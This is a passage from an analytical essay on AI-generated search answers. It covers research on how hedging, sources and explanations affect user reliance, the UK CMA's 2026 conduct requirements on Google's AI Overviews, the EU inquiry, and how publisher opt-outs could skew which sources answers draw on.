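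How much hedging helps users depends on when the system does it. If it adds the same phrase to right and wrong answers, users can't tell which to reject. Coloured warnings on uncertain figures helped people choose between cars because the colours appeared where the model was likely to be wrong.

Descriptions of sources have a good chance of working because they don't require a click. The students in Haas and Unkel's study rated credibility differently depending on the type of publisher named in an extract, even though reputation had only a modest effect on what people opened. A label such as "sells magnesium" beside a link might therefore change how readers judge a claim even if they never visit the shop. Reading it would take a second or two. However, the system would have to identify commercial ties correctly, and readers could take a missing label as a sign that a source is independent.

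Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response also included sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation is therefore a poor safeguard unless the reader also gets something to check it against.

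The inconsistency result suggests that showing disagreement between sources helps. But stance labels on search results led people with firm views to open more varied pages without changing their opinions in any systematic way, so showing disagreement may do more for undecided readers. Wording such as "Most trials in older adults found no benefit, but two shops recommend it" would avoid a false balance, because the reader can see who disagrees and on what basis.

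A more demanding design asks for the user's judgement before showing the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other designs meant to discourage quick acceptance, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's suggestion when it was wrong) more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

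Answering a question before seeing search results doesn't by itself protect people from being misled. In the featured-snippet experiment on medical questions, everyone answered before seeing the results page, and an incorrect snippet still halved the share of correct answers. Users may need to give a reason with their first answer, so that they can compare it with the system's reasons.

Few people would tolerate such a step on every search. If it took ten seconds and someone searched 20 times a day, it would add more than three minutes a day, mostly to simple searches such as those for opening hours and football scores. Limiting the step to contested health or political questions, perhaps one search in twenty, would reduce that to ten seconds. But the system would have to identify those questions, and people could still switch to a rival without the step.

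Features that help users check answers can lower their ratings of a system even when their judgement improves, which is a problem for all these designs. Someone other than the company and its users may have to insist on such features.

### The UK order

On June 3, 2026, the CMA imposed its first legally binding conduct requirement on Google under the UK's new digital markets law. It mainly requires Google to let publishers (anyone who puts content on the web) keep their pages out of its generative AI, to explain how it uses those pages and report how users engage with them, and to take reasonable steps to attribute them. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based.

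Most of this came into force six months later, on December 3, 2026, under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google has until March 3, 2027 to let publishers stop its search answers from drawing on individual pages.

The part on attribution, which matters most to users, requires attribution to be clear and accurate and to give users a clear way to reach the source. But it also allows Google to take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". A first link halfway down an overview wouldn't obviously break that rule. The CMA says it avoided prescribing a design because people can reasonably disagree about the best one and because a rigid rule could make answers harder to use.

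The CMA also dropped two ideas from its draft that would have told users more, including a reference to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such sources are hard to identify and that it might show dozens of irrelevant links. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and technically difficult to apply, so readers still can't tell from the links which page most influenced a conclusion.

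The other idea was to have Google publish measures of how accurate its answers are. The CMA decided this could put Google at an unfair disadvantage, because its rivals publish no figures to compare with Google's. Google now has to explain how it ensures and measures accuracy, but it does not have to publish the results. The concern about competition is reasonable, but the decision leaves users dependent on outside audits for the error rate. A rule covering all the large AI search services would have avoided the disadvantage to Google, though the CMA can impose this kind of requirement only on companies it has designated.

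Some publishers wanted a formal procedure for correcting wrong attributions. The CMA considered this too burdensome for an index of several billion websites and thought the existing thumbs up and thumbs down buttons gave Google useful information. According to the CMA's later summary, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must publish information on how publishers can flag missing or inaccurate attribution. Publishers are well placed to notice when an answer misquotes their pages, so their reports could catch errors that readers miss.

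Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months in the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The detailed figures are confidential, but the CMA expects Google to publish a summary or an edited version. The CMA may also collect data on how many links answers contain and how often they appear, to judge whether attribution is working. This data could help test Google's October claims, especially if it also included where the links appear.

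Two related measures affect users more indirectly. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features. The CMA also consulted on a user-choice requirement in September, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026). Neither the publisher order nor the ranking order requires an answer to mention when sources disagree or an important one is missing.

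### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses online content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in ordinary search. The investigation also covers YouTube videos. In its June decision, the CMA said the investigation could affect its review of the UK order.

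Google began testing an opt-out for AI features in Search in June 2026, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported that all websites worldwide had access to it by August 31. The opt-out weakens the complaint that publishers can't refuse, at least from that date, but it doesn't settle the question of payment. Since this is a competition case, a finding against Google might change which sources its answers can use, without making the answers any more accurate.

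### How publisher opt-outs could narrow an answer

Google lets website owners include their site in generative search features or exclude it. Inclusion is the default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google says in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that an excluded site will neither appear in the generated answers nor help to ground them. It also promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

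Publishers don't all have the same reasons to withdraw from generated answers. A newspaper funded by advertising loses money when people read a summary instead of its page. A supplement shop gains if the summary recommends its tablets, even if nobody clicks. A larger share of the sites that remain could therefore be ones with something to sell.

In the invented magnesium search, eight of the ten pages mention magnesium. Five are in favour, two are undecided, and one, the review of trials, finds little or no benefit in older adults. Suppose the newspaper, the health magazine and the journal that published the review all opt out. The system is left with three pages in favour, two of which come from sellers, and the two undecided pages. It can no longer use the review, which was the strongest evidence against magnesium. An answer that reported all five remaining pages correctly could still mislead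 an older reader.

How often this would happen depends on how many publishers make the same point. If each publisher independently has a 20% chance of opting out, a point that appears on three publishers' pages has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of disappearing from the pool. The chance is 20% if the point appears on only one page, or on three pages with the same owner, since a single decision would remove all three. Opt-outs would therefore remove little from well-covered topics but could remove a great deal from local news and specialist research.

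The CMA expects no significant harm to quality from a related control, which lets publishers keep their content out of model training. It argues that Google already has a very large index and can pay for content it needs. The same reasoning should hold for grounding on popular subjects, but a large index doesn't help if the only page with the relevant fact is withheld.

Publishers may not opt out in large numbers. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation argued that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave. A newspaper that opts out alone will probably still appear below an overview, now written from its competitors' pages, so it loses its citation without getting its readers back. Publishers would have more power if many left together, and the CMA hopes the option to leave will help them negotiate payment. If the money supported better reporting, the number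 of good sources could eventually grow.

With control over single pages, a publisher could withdraw one article that Google keeps misquoting and leave the rest of its site available. But the CMA also expects this finer control to make opting out practical for more publishers, which could leave more pages missing overall.

The ranked list becomes more valuable as publishers opt out, because it can still include pages the generated answer isn't allowed to use. But a reader has no reason to look for them if the answer seems complete. Google could add a line such as "Some relevant pages don't permit use in AI answers" whenever excluded pages rank highly for the query. It already has the rankings and the opt-outs, and the line would point the reader to the list without revealing anything the publisher has withheld.
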